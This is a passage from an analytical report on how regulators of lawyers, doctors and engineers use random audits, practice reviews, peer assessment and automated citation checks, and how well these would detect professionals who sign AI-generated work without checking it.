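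This signal would get weaker as scribes improved. If only 2% of drafts had a problem, 200 drafts would contain about four, and a careful doctor might edit only slightly more notes than one who read none. Doctors could also defeat the measure by changing a word in each note. Somebody would have to choose the cut-off for a low correction rate and update it whenever the software changed, whereas an overdraft is already a defined event.

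The vendor also has a conflict of interest, since its customers are the clinics whose doctors it would report. New Jersey avoided a similar problem by requiring banks to report as a condition of holding client money. Ontario, which approves AI scribes for its doctors, could make the release of editing data a condition of approval. It would need to ensure that the data were complete, unlike those at Davis. Even complete data wouldn't identify a doctor who edits notes diligently but accepts a wrong diagnosis from another AI tool.

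Engineering has no obvious equivalent. Building officials could notify the regulator whenever they revoke an occupancy permit or order emergency repairs because of a design fault. Like an overdraft notice, this would not require anyone to know the cause, so it would catch bad designs whether or not the engineer used AI. But these notices would often come years after the engineer sealed the drawings. Rejected permit applications would give an earlier warning, though officials also send plans back for harmless reasons such as missing paperwork. In towns that rely on the engineer's seal instead of recalculating the design, officials would miss a faulty beam when they reviewed the application.

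## What proactive reviews have found

Judges, colleagues and banks can report only the problems they come across. A regulator can also examine professionals whom nobody has reported, and if it selects them at random, it can estimate how common a problem is across the whole profession. Several regulators have done this for years, mostly through systems reviews. Work-product reviews are less common, but normally only they would find an error that an AI tool has introduced into a client's file.

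### New Jersey's random audits of law firms

Iowa began auditing law firms at random in 1973, and New Jersey has done so since July 1981. In 2024, no state with more lawyers than New Jersey had a random audit programme, although California was preparing one.

The New Jersey Office of Attorney Ethics selects law firms for random audits by matching computer-generated random four-digit numbers to the last four digits of firms' main telephone numbers. It ignores area codes, so a solo practice in a small town has the same chance of selection as a large firm in Newark. The office skips any firm it has randomly audited in the past five years.

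The firm gets two to four weeks' written notice. An auditor interviews the responsible lawyer and then examines and tests the firm's financial records, which takes a full day on average. State rules set the standard, for example by requiring firms to reconcile their client accounts every month and keep records for seven years, and by banning the use of cash-machine cards with those accounts.

Before leaving, the auditor reviews the findings with the lawyer and hands over a checklist of any faults. A letter then confirms the faults, and the firm has 45 days to explain how it has corrected each one. If the firm doesn't answer, a final letter gives it ten more days, after which the office may open a disciplinary investigation.

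Most audits end with the letter of corrections or with nothing to correct:

| Year | Audits | Referred for investigation | Share referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 454 | 42 | 9% |
| 2021 | 487 | 14 | 3% |
| 2022 | 753 | 41 | 5% |
| 2023 | 769 | 50 | 7% |
| 2024 | 744 | 45 | 6% |

In 2024 the state's Supreme Court disciplined 16 lawyers whom only the audits had detected, and it disbarred three of them. The 16 made up 13% of the 122 lawyers who received final discipline that year, or one for every 47 audits. Another 92 lawyers were disciplined in cases that came from neither audits nor overdraft notices. That is one for every 32 grievances, though not all of those cases began with a grievance. An audit of a randomly chosen firm was therefore nearly as likely to lead to discipline as a grievance was. The comparison is rough, because many of these cases began in earlier years and because breaches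 of bookkeeping rules are easy to prove from the books.

Over more than four decades, 1.5% of the audits have found serious violations such as misappropriation of clients' money. The office concludes that 98.5% of firms handle that money honestly. Because firms are selected at random, the 1.5% figure can also be used to roughly estimate how much misconduct goes undetected. Applied to New Jersey's 13,853 law firms, it gives about 200 firms, more than the number of lawyers the state disciplines in a year for all misconduct. This estimate assumes the long-run average holds for today's firms, and clients or banks would eventually have exposed some of the offenders. It could also be too low, since a lawyer with two weeks' warning of an audit may be able to put missing money back.

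Since 1981 the state has disciplined 286 lawyers whose serious financial misconduct came to light solely because a computer picked their firm:

| Penalty | Lawyers |
|---|---|
| Disbarment | 116 |
| Suspension | 26 |
| Censure | 35 |
| Reprimand | 78 |
| Admonition | 31 |

Four in ten lost their licences, so the audits have not just been catching untidy bookkeepers.

The programme is also cheap. The Supreme Court of New Jersey Disciplinary Oversight Committee's *2026 Attorney Discipline Budget* (2025) proposes $1,018,316 for the audit staff, about 5% of the $19.3 million budget for the whole disciplinary system. That is about $1,400 per audit at the 2024 volume, not counting the investigators and lawyers who take over referred cases.

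The office believes the audits also deter theft, though it accepts that nobody can measure the effect. With 744 audits a year, a firm has roughly a 5% chance of being audited in any year and about a 40% chance over ten years, which is probably enough to worry a lawyer tempted to borrow from a client account.

These audits are systems reviews. They work well because theft leaves traces in bank records, which an auditor can compare with the firm's own. The auditors have no reason to read a contract or a letter of advice, and if they did, they would have nothing as simple as a bank statement to check it against.

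### Self-assessment in New South Wales

American lawyer discipline developed when most lawyers practised alone. In *On Further Reflection*, Schneyer doubts that it suits modern law firms, where good conduct depends on management as well as individual lawyers.

New South Wales, Australia, began to regulate law firm management directly in 2001, when it allowed firms to become ordinary companies with outside shareholders. In return, a lawyer on the company's board had to maintain "appropriate management systems" for meeting lawyers' professional duties, a term the law didn't define. Fortney and Gordon (2012), in *Adopting Law Firm Management Systems to Survive and Thrive*, describe how the regulator, the Office of the Legal Services Commissioner, worked out a definition after a three-day forum in 2003. The 35 participants included practising lawyers, educators and people from the profession's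 insurer. They agreed that firms should assess themselves and decided against detailed rules.

The self-assessment form covers ten areas:

1. competent work, to avoid negligence
2. communication with clients
3. delay
4. transfers of documents and files
5. fees and billing
6. conflicts of interest
7. record-keeping
8. promises to courts and regulators
9. supervision of staff
10. clients' money

After a firm becomes a company, the regulator sends the form to its lawyer-director, who rates the firm in each area. If the director rates the firm as compliant, the regulator replies that no further action is needed. If not, the regulator offers guidance and asks for progress updates. It can also audit a firm, and a director who fails to maintain proper systems can lose the right to practise.

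The Office of the Legal Services Commissioner's *Annual Report 2008-09* describes a study of 620 of these self-assessment forms. After a firm assessed itself, its yearly number of complaints per lawyer fell, on average, to well under a third of the earlier rate. *Regulating Law Firm Ethics Management* (Parker, Gordon and Mark 2010) reports that the drop was statistically significant, but that firms that rated their own systems highly did no better than firms that gave themselves low ratings.

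Filling in the form may have helped firms by making directors think about problems they had ignored, whatever rating they then chose. In a later survey by Fortney and Gordon, most of the directors who answered agreed that they had learned from the exercise and that it had helped their firms serve clients better. Alternatively, the ratings may have been unreliable, since directors had every reason to describe their firms as compliant. If so, we can infer little from the finding about whether better systems lead to better conduct.

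The study's bigger weakness is that it measured success by complaints. The regulator built the form from a list of common causes of complaint, so firms that worked through it were likely to fix those problems, many of which have little to do with the quality of legal work. Of the 2,851 written complaints the regulator received in 2008–09, it classed 1,724 (60%) as consumer disputes and the rest as investigations. A firm that starts returning calls and explaining its bills will probably face fewer complaints even if its advice is no better.

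There are other reasons for caution. All the firms had recently become companies, which may have changed how they were run in ways unrelated to the form. Two of the three researchers worked for the regulator, one of them as commissioner, though a university grant paid for the study. None of this makes a fall of two-thirds implausible, and having fewer angry clients is a benefit. But the fall is not evidence that the firms made fewer mistakes that clients couldn't see.

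In the self-assessment, each firm reviews its own systems. Two of the ten areas, competence and supervision, concern the work itself, and the supervision guidance mentions quality assurance of what staff produce. But a director can report compliance in both areas without anyone opening a file. The regulator chooses which firms to audit based on their answers on the form, their complaint histories and whether they have met other requirements. A firm that reports no problems and has few complaints is therefore unlikely to be audited, even if its lawyers never check what their software writes.

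### British Columbia's audits of engineers

British Columbia began random audits of individual engineers and geoscientists in July 2023. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Individual Audit Program* sets a target of auditing 1% of individuals a year. At that rate, an engineer with a 40-year career has about a one-in-three chance of being audited.

An assessor reads the engineer's documents, may interview the engineer, and checks continuing education, quality management, compliance with the code of ethics, and whether the engineer has declared the right areas of practice. If the assessor finds minor faults, the engineer has to submit a plan to correct them. Major faults go to a committee, which can close the file, order another audit or a more technical practice review, or pass the case to investigators.

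The individual audits exempt trainees, people on parental, medical or compassionate leave, and those whose employer has recently passed an audit. They also exempt sole practitioners, who have no colleagues to catch their errors, so they can't show how sole practitioners compare with other professionals. The regulator also audits firms, and those audits may cover many sole practitioners.

In the first year, the audits found mostly administrative faults. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Individual Audit Program Has Positive Results* (2024) reports that engineers did not always keep their declared areas of practice up to date and needed more help with their continuing education plans. The regulator ran a webinar, improved its templates and made the audit questionnaire quicker to fill in. Engineers rated the audits' benefit 4 out of 5.

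An out-of-date declaration can matter. The province has disciplined engineers for working outside their expertise, and an audit that compares an engineer's declared practice with their actual practice could give early warning of this. But an engineer who works in the right field and keeps good training records can pass the audit while making serious calculation errors.

The regulator has published more about how smoothly its audits run than about how many engineers fail them. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *February 20 2026 Board Meeting OPEN SESSION Package* (2026) reports two measures of its audits and practice reviews. They are the share of faults fixed on time, which was 96% for individuals and 94% for firms, and how engineers and firms rate the experience. Neither shows how common the faults are, although a random audit is one of the few tools that could.

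The province's practice reviews examine work products more closely. According to Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Firm Practice Review Program*, a review of a firm covers three to five project files and an interview, and the assessor is usually an expert in the relevant field. The regulator's committee can then close the matter, restrict the firm's practice or refer it for investigation. However, a firm normally faces a review only after an audit, a complaint or an investigation has found a problem.

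A random audit can lead to a work-product review only if it finds something wrong with the engineer's training, quality management, ethics or declared field. An engineer with good paperwork stays at the first stage, where nobody is likely to redo a calculation.

### Alberta's reviews of firms

Alberta reviews many more firms. Its regulator, the Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists of Alberta (APEGA), completed 901 practice reviews in 2024, covering 16% of the companies that hold its permits. It chooses companies based on factors such as size, industry and signs of non-compliance in its data, so the results can't be generalised to all firms. It also carried out 599 reviews of cancelled permits and referred 49 companies to the team that deals with unlicensed practice.

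The reviews compare a company's practices, such as how it authenticates documents, oversees its engineers and manages outsourced work, with the regulator's requirements. APEGA says in its 2025 annual report that they "aren't technical reviews of engineering or geoscience projects or outputs". The manager in charge says they are a way to correct misunderstandings and are "absolutely not an investigation".

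There is a good case for that approach. Companies are more likely to speak openly to a coach than to a prosecutor, and the regulator could hardly have checked designs in 901 reviews in a year. The reviews could also have some value for AI. A company that sends calculations to an outside firm has to show who takes responsibility for them. A reviewer could ask who takes responsibility for calculations that come from software, though the answer would only be the company's own account of what it does.

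The regulator reserves its most intensive reviews for the highest risks, and only 12 were complete or under way in 2024. These reviews can include site visits and can follow an infrastructure failure. In May 2025 the regulator finished a large review of the City of Calgary's engineering practices, which it had begun after a major water main broke. The reviewers examined extensive documents to see whether the practices met legal requirements and professional standards, so even this was mainly a systems review.

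Discipline in Alberta is much rarer than review. APEGA, the regulator, reports that its discipline committee completed four hearings in 2025, all of which ended in findings of unprofessional conduct or unskilled practice. The low number of hearings doesn't mean that the reviews are failing, because hearings deal with cases serious enough to punish and the reviews are not designed to find bad engineering.

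### Quebec's inspections beside its investigations

The Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec's *Rapport annuel* (2026) gives figures for both inspections and complaints, so the two can be compared. In the year to March 2026, inspectors made 2,967 visits to engineers, equal to about 4.6% of the profession's 65,008 members. Engineers also returned 2,633 self-assessment questionnaires. The inspection committee gives priority to engineers who have never been inspected.

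The order chose only 15% of the inspected engineers at random, and these came from fields it considers lower-risk, including new fields. It selected the other 85% because of their field, their profile or a specific signal, such as a professional liability claim, which engineers must declare. Quebec therefore already uses insurance information in a way that few other regulators do.

After the inspections, the order reported 44 members (1.5% of visits) to its syndic, the official who investigates misconduct. The committee also made 16 recommendations for compulsory training or supervised practice, 13 of which would limit the engineer's right to practise in the meantime.

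The syndic received 398 requests for investigation in the same year:

| Source of the request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The public and various organisations | 209 | 53% |
| Other engineers | 74 | 19% |
| The syndic's own initiative or other parts of the order | 115 | 29% |

If all 44 reports from inspections became requests, they made up about 11% of Quebec's total. New Jersey's audits supplied a similar share, 13%, but of disciplined lawyers, a later stage than requests. Quebec's requests led to 282 investigation files on 249 engineers. The syndic filed only 15 complaints with the disciplinary council and sent warnings to 97 engineers.

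Outsiders and other engineers made 283 requests, or about one for every 230 members, while inspections led to a report for about one visit in 67. The rate for inspections was more than three times as high, as we should expect when inspectors choose mostly engineers who already look risky. These figures don't show how many engineers would be reported if inspectors visited everyone. A random sample from all fields would answer that, but it would also use visits on low-risk engineers.

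The ordinary visits seem to be mainly systems reviews. They accompany a self-assessment questionnaire, and the programme's goals include orienting new members and reminding engineers of their ethical duties. The programme makes about 12 visits every working day, so it would have trouble redoing anyone's calculations. But it also aims to assess competence, so some inspectors may look at drawings or reports, and the line between the two kinds of review is less clear here than in Alberta.

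When there are grounds for concern, the committee can order an in-depth inspection of a particular engineer's competence. This step is the most likely to involve a close reading of the engineer's work. There were 30 such inspections in the year, one for about every 2,200 members.

### Doctors who read other doctors' records

In Ontario's peer assessments, one doctor reviews another's work product by reading a sample of their patient records. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario began the assessments around 1980 with randomly chosen doctors, and R. G. McAuley and colleagues reported the first five years of results in 1990. The assessors found serious deficiencies in the record-keeping or patient care of about 15% of the general practitioners and about 2% of the specialists.

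The 15% figure for general practitioners is ten times the 1.5% of New Jersey audits that found serious violations, but the two can't be compared directly because poor records are far less serious than theft. Poor records are also not the same as poor care, and the results for doctors are more than 40 years old, from a time of handwritten notes. Even so, the selection was random, so they reflect ordinary practice better than any count of complaints. If anything like 15% of doctors had serious deficiencies, only a tiny fraction of them could have faced discipline.

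The college has since moved many doctors to a quality improvement programme, in which they review some of their own records and write a plan to improve. The programme reaches more doctors at lower cost. But a doctor who missed an error when signing a note may miss it again on a second reading, and one who skips the checking in the clinic may also rush the review.

### Revalidation in Britain

Britain checks every licensed doctor, but mostly without reading patient records. Since December 2012, doctors have had to revalidate, normally every five years, by showing that they are up to date and fit to practise. Each doctor has a yearly appraisal with a colleague and collects evidence for it, including training, feedback from patients and colleagues, complaints, and attempts to improve care. A senior doctor called a responsible officer then makes a recommendation to the GMC.

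The responsible officer can recommend that the GMC revalidate the doctor, defer the decision, or note that the doctor has failed to engage with the process. A deferral gives the doctor more time, usually to collect missing evidence, and isn't a finding against them. None of these recommendations means that the doctor isn't good enough, so a responsible officer who believes that must raise a concern with the GMC separately, through the same system that deals with complaints. Revalidation outcomes therefore can't show what share of doctors practise badly.

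Dame Janet Smith's public inquiry into Harold Shipman, a general practitioner who murdered some 250 patients over more than two decades, raised this problem before revalidation began. In 2004 the inquiry criticised the GMC's plan to base revalidation on appraisal, because an appraisal is a supportive conversation and doesn't test whether a doctor is fit to practise. Few systems would catch a determined murderer, but the criticism applies more directly to ordinary carelessness, which doctors are unlikely to bring up in their own appraisals.

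Revalidation is a systems review, though some doctors include an audit of their own cases as evidence. It reaches doctors without any complaint, and at the yearly appraisal the appraiser can ask how a doctor checks AI-drafted notes, but would normally have to take the answer on trust.

### Second readings in radiology

Radiologists reread one another's work more systematically than most other professionals do. These second readings show how much another expert can find in work that nobody has complained about, although hospitals rather than regulators usually organise them.

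Mike Wu and colleagues (2014) combined 58 studies covering about 388,000 CT scans of adults. The second reader disagreed with the first in 7.7% of cases, and in 2.4% the discrepancy was major, which generally meant it could affect the patient's treatment. Second readers who could see the first report tended to disagree less often than those who couldn't, so a reviewer who starts from the original answer may miss some of its errors.

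A disagreement doesn't show which reader was wrong. In a 2010 study by Hani Abujudeh and colleagues, three experienced radiologists reread abdominal scans, including some they had originally interpreted themselves. They had major disagreements with their colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. The sample was small, but it is hard to call a first reading negligent when the same expert might read the scan differently the second time.

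Even major discrepancies, at a rate of 2.4%, would be a poor trigger for discipline. A radiologist with this average rate who reads 10,000 scans a year would have about 240 of them. A regulator would need hundreds of second readings to tell whether one radiologist's rate was much higher than other radiologists'. Ontario's assessors similarly judged each doctor on a whole sample of records, because almost any doctor would have a few bad notes.

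The comparison with Ontario also shows why some work is easier to review. The second radiologist looks at the same scan as the first and can do the whole job again. Doctors who review patient records see what a colleague wrote about a consultation, but not the consultation itself.

### Which reviews look at the work itself

| Programme | Who gets reviewed | What reviewers look at | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
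| New Jersey random audits | Law firms chosen by lot | Client accounts and bookkeeping | Systems |
| New South Wales self-assessment | Law firms that become companies | The firm's ratings of its own management | Systems |
| British Columbia individual audits | Engineers chosen by lot, with exemptions | Training, quality management, ethics, declared field | Systems |
| British Columbia practice reviews of firms | Firms with a known problem | Three to five project files | Work product |
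| Alberta practice reviews | Engineering firms chosen mainly by risk | Compliance with the regulator's requirements | Systems |
| Quebec inspection visits | Engineers, 85% targeted and 15% random | Questionnaire and visit | Mainly systems |
| Quebec in-depth inspections | Engineers who give grounds for concern | The engineer's competence | Probably work product |
| Ontario peer assessment | Doctors, originally chosen by lot | Patient records | Work product |
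| British revalidation | All licensed doctors | Appraisal, training and feedback | Systems |
| Second readings in radiology | Scans chosen by hospitals | The scan itself | Work product |

The regulators that review the most professionals mostly check systems rather than the work itself. Among the programmes for lawyers and engineers, work-product reviews are either rare or depend on an earlier warning, so they share some of the weaknesses of complaints. In British Columbia, an engineer's calculations are unlikely to be checked until something else has gone wrong. The main exceptions are in medicine, where another doctor can read records and scans fairly quickly. The closest example in engineering is the 2013 forest bridge inspections, which were run by a forestry watchdog rather than the engineers' regulator.

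The time required explains much of this. A New Jersey auditor can test a year of bank records in a day. To judge whether a contract was well drafted, a reviewer would need to learn what the client wanted and what the law required, and a structural engineer might need weeks to check a tower from scratch. Systems reviews are also easier to defend, because a missing reconciliation or training record is a fact, while two good lawyers may disagree about a clause.

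As a result, a professional who signs AI-generated work unread could easily pass most of these programmes. A solicitor in Sydney could truthfully report that the firm has a supervision policy, an engineer in Vancouver could produce a full training record, and a company in Edmonton could show a sound plan for authenticating documents.

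## Whether a practice review would detect AI misuse

Most existing reviews check only the systems around a professional's work, so a regulator would have to read some of each professional's ordinary work to find AI misuse without waiting for complaints. The success of these reviews would depend on how many files the reviewers read, how many errors they recognised and how many professionals they reached each year.

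### How many files a reviewer has to read

Suppose 5% of a professional's files contain an AI error. About 5% of the AI scribe drafts at Davis contained a potentially serious error, so this is a fair guess for a doctor who signs drafts unread. If *p* is the share of files with an error, *r* is the share of errors that the reviewer recognises, and the reviewer reads *n* files chosen at random, then:

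**chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p* × *r*)^*n***

If 5% of files contain an error, a reviewer who reads 10 files and recognises every error has a chance of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of finding at least one. The same reviewer needs 59 files for a 95% chance. Real reviewers miss some errors, and one who recognises only 60% of them has a 26% chance with 10 files and needs 99 files to reach 95%.

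| Share of files with an error | Chance with 10 files, recognising all errors | Chance with 10 files, recognising 60% | Files needed for a 95% chance, recognising all | Files needed, recognising 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 6% | 299 | 498 |
| 5% | 40% | 26% | 59 | 99 |
| 20% | 89% | 72% | 14 | 24 |

Even 60% may be generous for omissions, which a signed note doesn't reveal.

Most professionals would also go years without a review. If a regulator reviews 1% of them each year, which is British Columbia's target for engineers, a professional has about a 10% chance of being reviewed within ten years. If a review covers 10 files and the reviewer recognizes 60% of the errors in them, a professional who misuses AI for the whole decade has about a 2.5% chance of a review finding an error.

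The same programme would be much better at measuring misuse than at catching it. In a profession of 10,000, reviewing 1% means reading 1,000 files a year. At the rates above, the reviewers would find about 30 errors, and the regulator could estimate that reviewers would find an error in roughly 2% to 4% of files. This range would be wider if a few professionals made most of the errors. By adding files with known errors to the pile, the regulator could also estimate how many errors the reviewers miss. No regulator of lawyers, doctors or engineers seems to have such a figure for AI errors.

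### Choosing whom to review

Reviews catch more misuse when the regulator targets them by risk. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 professionals misuse AI. A hundred random reviews would reach about ten of them and catch two or three. If the regulator had warning signs that tripled a misuser's chance of being selected, the same hundred reviews would reach 30 and catch about eight. A misuser's chance of discovery over ten years would rise from about 2.5% to about 7%.

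Complaints are the easiest source of warning signs. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Guide to the Compliance Audit Program for Individual Registrants* (2025) describes how a committee sets risk criteria each year using trends in complaints, discipline and earlier audits. Staff then pick individuals at random from the groups that meet those criteria. If audits find more faults in one field, the regulator can audit more engineers from that field the next year.

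The audit results matter because complaints would steer reviewers towards problems that clients already notice. How often doctors edit AI drafts would be a better signal, if vendors supplied that data. Vignoles suggests that regulators could also use AI to assess risk early, but calls this controversial because the reasons for a decision may be opaque.

Targeting also makes the results unrepresentative of the whole profession unless the regulator knows each group's chance of selection and adjusts for it. Quebec's practice of choosing a minority of engineers at random would still allow a simple profession-wide estimate if the random group came from every field instead of mainly low-risk ones.

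### What a single error would prove

Careful professionals also make mistakes, so finding one error would be weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 professionals are careless and have errors in 5% of their files, while the other 900 are careful and have errors in 1%. Reviewers who read 10 files from each professional and recognised every error would flag about 40 careless professionals and 86 careful ones, so about two-thirds of those flagged would be careful.

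A second sample separates the careless professionals from the careful ones fairly well. If the reviewers read 50 more files from each flagged person and act only when they find at least two more errors, about 29 careless and 8 careful professionals remain flagged. This adds 6,300 files to the original 10,000. The second sample still wouldn't show why the errors occurred, and a regulator that wanted to discipline anyone would need evidence of how that person had used the tool.

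### The records a reviewer would need

The most useful records would show which files involved AI, what the tool produced, what the professional changed and what they checked it against. Without the tool's draft to compare with the final version, a reviewer might take a wrong statement of law for the lawyer's own mistake and not see that the lawyer had copied it word for word.

Accounting has come closest to a rule of this kind. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, requires firms to prepare audit papers that an experienced auditor with no connection to the job could follow. The papers must show who did the work, who reviewed it and when, and firms must keep them for seven years. An inspector can therefore examine how the work was checked as well as its result.

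Of the three professions, engineers in British Columbia seem to have the strongest requirements. Under the audit guide, assessors confirm that engineers document the checking of their work, obtain independent reviews of structural designs and keep the right project files. Assessors may also ask for examples from real projects. An engineer who issues structural designs without documented independent reviews can receive the most serious kind of finding. None of the guide's eight quality standards is specific to AI, but an engineer who used AI for a calculation would still have to show that somebody had checked it. But the check may be only a signature, and the standards don't clearly require the engineer to keep the tool's first answer.

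Medical rules mostly require practitioners to review AI output but not to keep evidence that they did. Since September 2025, Texas law has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. The confirmation step that Ontario's Auditor General recommended would at least leave some evidence of review. Regulators of lawyers likewise mostly require them to verify AI output but let them decide what proof to keep. Rules that require professionals to save AI drafts or log their checks seem to be rare in all three professions.

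Such rules would have drawbacks. Clinics delete recordings of consultations partly to protect patients, and stored recordings can be stolen. Professionals who know that a regulator may read their logs might also turn to a chatbot on a personal phone, where the risk to clients is greater and the regulator cannot see the logs. Keeping the draft and final version for a few months, without the recording, would avoid some of these problems, but reviewers could not find an allergy that the patient mentioned and the draft left out.

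### Whether expert reviewers agree

Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as deficient work. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the Harvard study of New York hospitals, kappa was 0.61 for whether medical care had injured a patient but only 0.24 for whether negligence was to blame. *The Reliability of Peer Assessments of Quality of Care* (Goldman, 1992) reviewed 12 studies and found that doctors' agreement about quality was only slightly better than chance.

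In Hayward and Hofer's *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), 14 trained doctors made 383 reviews of 111 deaths at American veterans' hospitals. When one reviewer judged a death probably or definitely preventable, the next reviewer agreed 16% of the time and called it definitely not preventable 18% of the time. A doctor could therefore reasonably object to losing a licence over one reviewer's opinion.

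Much of the disagreement among reviewers is about judgement, such as whether a reasonable doctor would have ordered another test. Questions about AI misuse can be more factual, and two reviewers should usually agree on whether a note matches a recording or whether a court decision contains a quotation. There are far fewer comparable studies of lawyers and engineers.

Proactive reviews also have an advantage over complaints, because the reviewer usually doesn't know the outcome. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of identical care that ended in either temporary or permanent injury. The share of ratings that judged the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one. A regulator that acts on complaints mostly sees cases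 with bad outcomes and may judge them too harshly. It may also be too lenient about the same conduct when nobody was hurt.

### Whether the threat of review changes behaviour

A review programme that catches few people could still be worthwhile if it made everyone else more careful, but in the simplest economic model that would take very large penalties. In this model, a professional compares the benefit of cutting corners with the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Suppose not checking AI output saves a lawyer half an hour a week, worth $5,000 a year at $200 an hour, and a suspension would cost $100,000. Over ten years the lawyer gains $50,000, while a 2.5% chance of suspension in that time costs $2,500 on average. The penalty would have to be $2 million to offset the gain.

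Many professionals check their work out of pride, concern for clients or fear of embarrassment. Few weigh the penalty against their chance of being caught, which people often misjudge. Criminologists have generally found that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, which favours frequent, light reviews over rare ones with heavy penalties.

Evidence from accounting suggests that inspections improve work. Some countries let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audit companies listed in America, while others refused. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors subject to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that refused inspectors may differ in other ways, and these measures are only indirect signs of a good audit. Inspections haven't made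 deficient work rare. In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found that firms had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in about four in ten of the audits examined, though the inspectors chose many of those audits because they looked risky.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. It reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The repeated measurements were a form of work-product review, but the experiment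 also changed how the auditors were paid, so the results can't be attributed to the review alone.

Hospitals also respond to audits. Shi (2024), in *Monitoring for Waste*, studied audits of unnecessary hospital care paid for by Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Each dollar spent on the audits saved the government $24 to $29, mostly by changing hospitals' later decisions rather than by recovering past payments. Hospitals lost money on each rejected claim, which is a much stronger incentive than a small chance of a reprimand.

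These examples involve deliberate or profitable conduct. A doctor who trusts an AI scribe too much may not notice the lapse, in which case the threat of a review can't deter it. The threat could still encourage clinics to set up second checks.

### Cost, confidentiality and small practices

If a reviewer needs two hours for each legal file and charges $200 an hour, a 10-file review costs $4,000, nearly three times the cost of a random audit in New Jersey. Reviewing 1% of the 97,000 lawyers in Illinois would cost about $3.9 million a year, or $40 per lawyer in the state. Reviewing 59 files instead of 10 would raise that to about $240 per lawyer. These costs look affordable for law and medicine, but an engineering regulator could probably afford to review only selected calculations. AI tools could reduce the cost by comparing drafts with final versions, though a reviewer who used the same model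 as the professional might miss the same errors.

Confidentiality makes it harder to review lawyers than doctors, whose regulators in Ontario have read patient records for decades. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, and it belongs to the client. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal held that Britain's audit regulator could not make Sports Direct, a retailer, hand over privileged documents for an investigation of its auditor. American courts have mostly held that a client who voluntarily shows a privileged document to a government agency can no longer withhold it from others. Reviewers would therefore need either a law that gives them access without ending the privilege, or the client's consent and the same protection for the privilege.

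File review in law is nevertheless possible. In England and Wales, the Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers for people who can't afford them, has experienced lawyers read samples of firms' files and rate the work from excellent to failing. The agency has access to the files because it pays for the work. No such funder reviews the work lawyers do for private clients.

Secrecy can also protect the professional under review. British Columbia law keeps audit records confidential, which should make engineers more candid. But the audit committee must tell the authorities about a risk of significant harm. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that an engineer is incompetent or has committed misconduct, it must also notify the investigation committee when the public interest requires it. The investigation committee then handles the matter like a complaint.

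Small practices would feel the burden most, since a sole practitioner has no compliance staff to assemble the files. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left the market for auditing listed companies after the United States tightened its rules in 2002 and introduced inspections. Those that left tended to do worse work than those that stayed, so the departures probably raised average quality. Similar departures in law would be less welcome if they left a small town without a lawyer. Exempting small practices would still be a mistake, because many of the lawyers caught with fabricated citations work alone. British Columbia's programme for firms covers sole practitioners through regular training and audits.

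### Checking every court filing automatically

To catch fabricated citations, a regulator could use a computer to look up every citation in every public filing instead of sampling, which would raise the chance of review from 1% a year to nearly 100%. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, already offers a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

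Automated checks can find fabrications that judges miss. Charlotin built a checker called PelAIkan and ran it on a brief in *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas case in which a man represented himself. The judge gave a warning without establishing whether the brief contained fabricated material, but the checker identified at least two fabrications.

A flagged citation doesn't prove misuse. In *Gharavi v. Google*, another case in Charlotin's database, a non-existent decision had come from the research service Bloomberg Law, and the judge refused to impose sanctions because the error was inadvertent. A checker could also flag genuine citations. If it failed to find 1% of them because they were new, unpublished or mistyped, a brief with 20 genuine citations would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag. If 2% of 10,000 briefs contained a fabricated citation, the checker would flag all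 200 of them and nearly 1,800 clean ones. That is still workable, because a clerk could ask the lawyer for a copy of the missing decision, and a lawyer who had cited a genuine one could usually send it the same day.

Misreadings of real cases would get through, because spotting them still takes a careful reader. According to Hicks, catching an overturned decision requires a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case, and catching a weak argument requires a lawyer who knows the client. In research by the legal AI company Harvey that Hicks cites, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up or dropped good arguments from earlier filings.

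Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing cited real cases but attributed nonexistent quotations to them. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. A program that checked quotations against the cited cases would have flagged the first version but not the second. The firm might well have passed a systems review too, because it had an AI policy, had trained more than 200 employees, and had an AI subcommittee, which the lawyer chaired. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

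Covering all court filings is difficult in practice because state courts keep their records separately, while federal filings are all in one electronic system. The Free Law Project plans to add filings from courts in five states.

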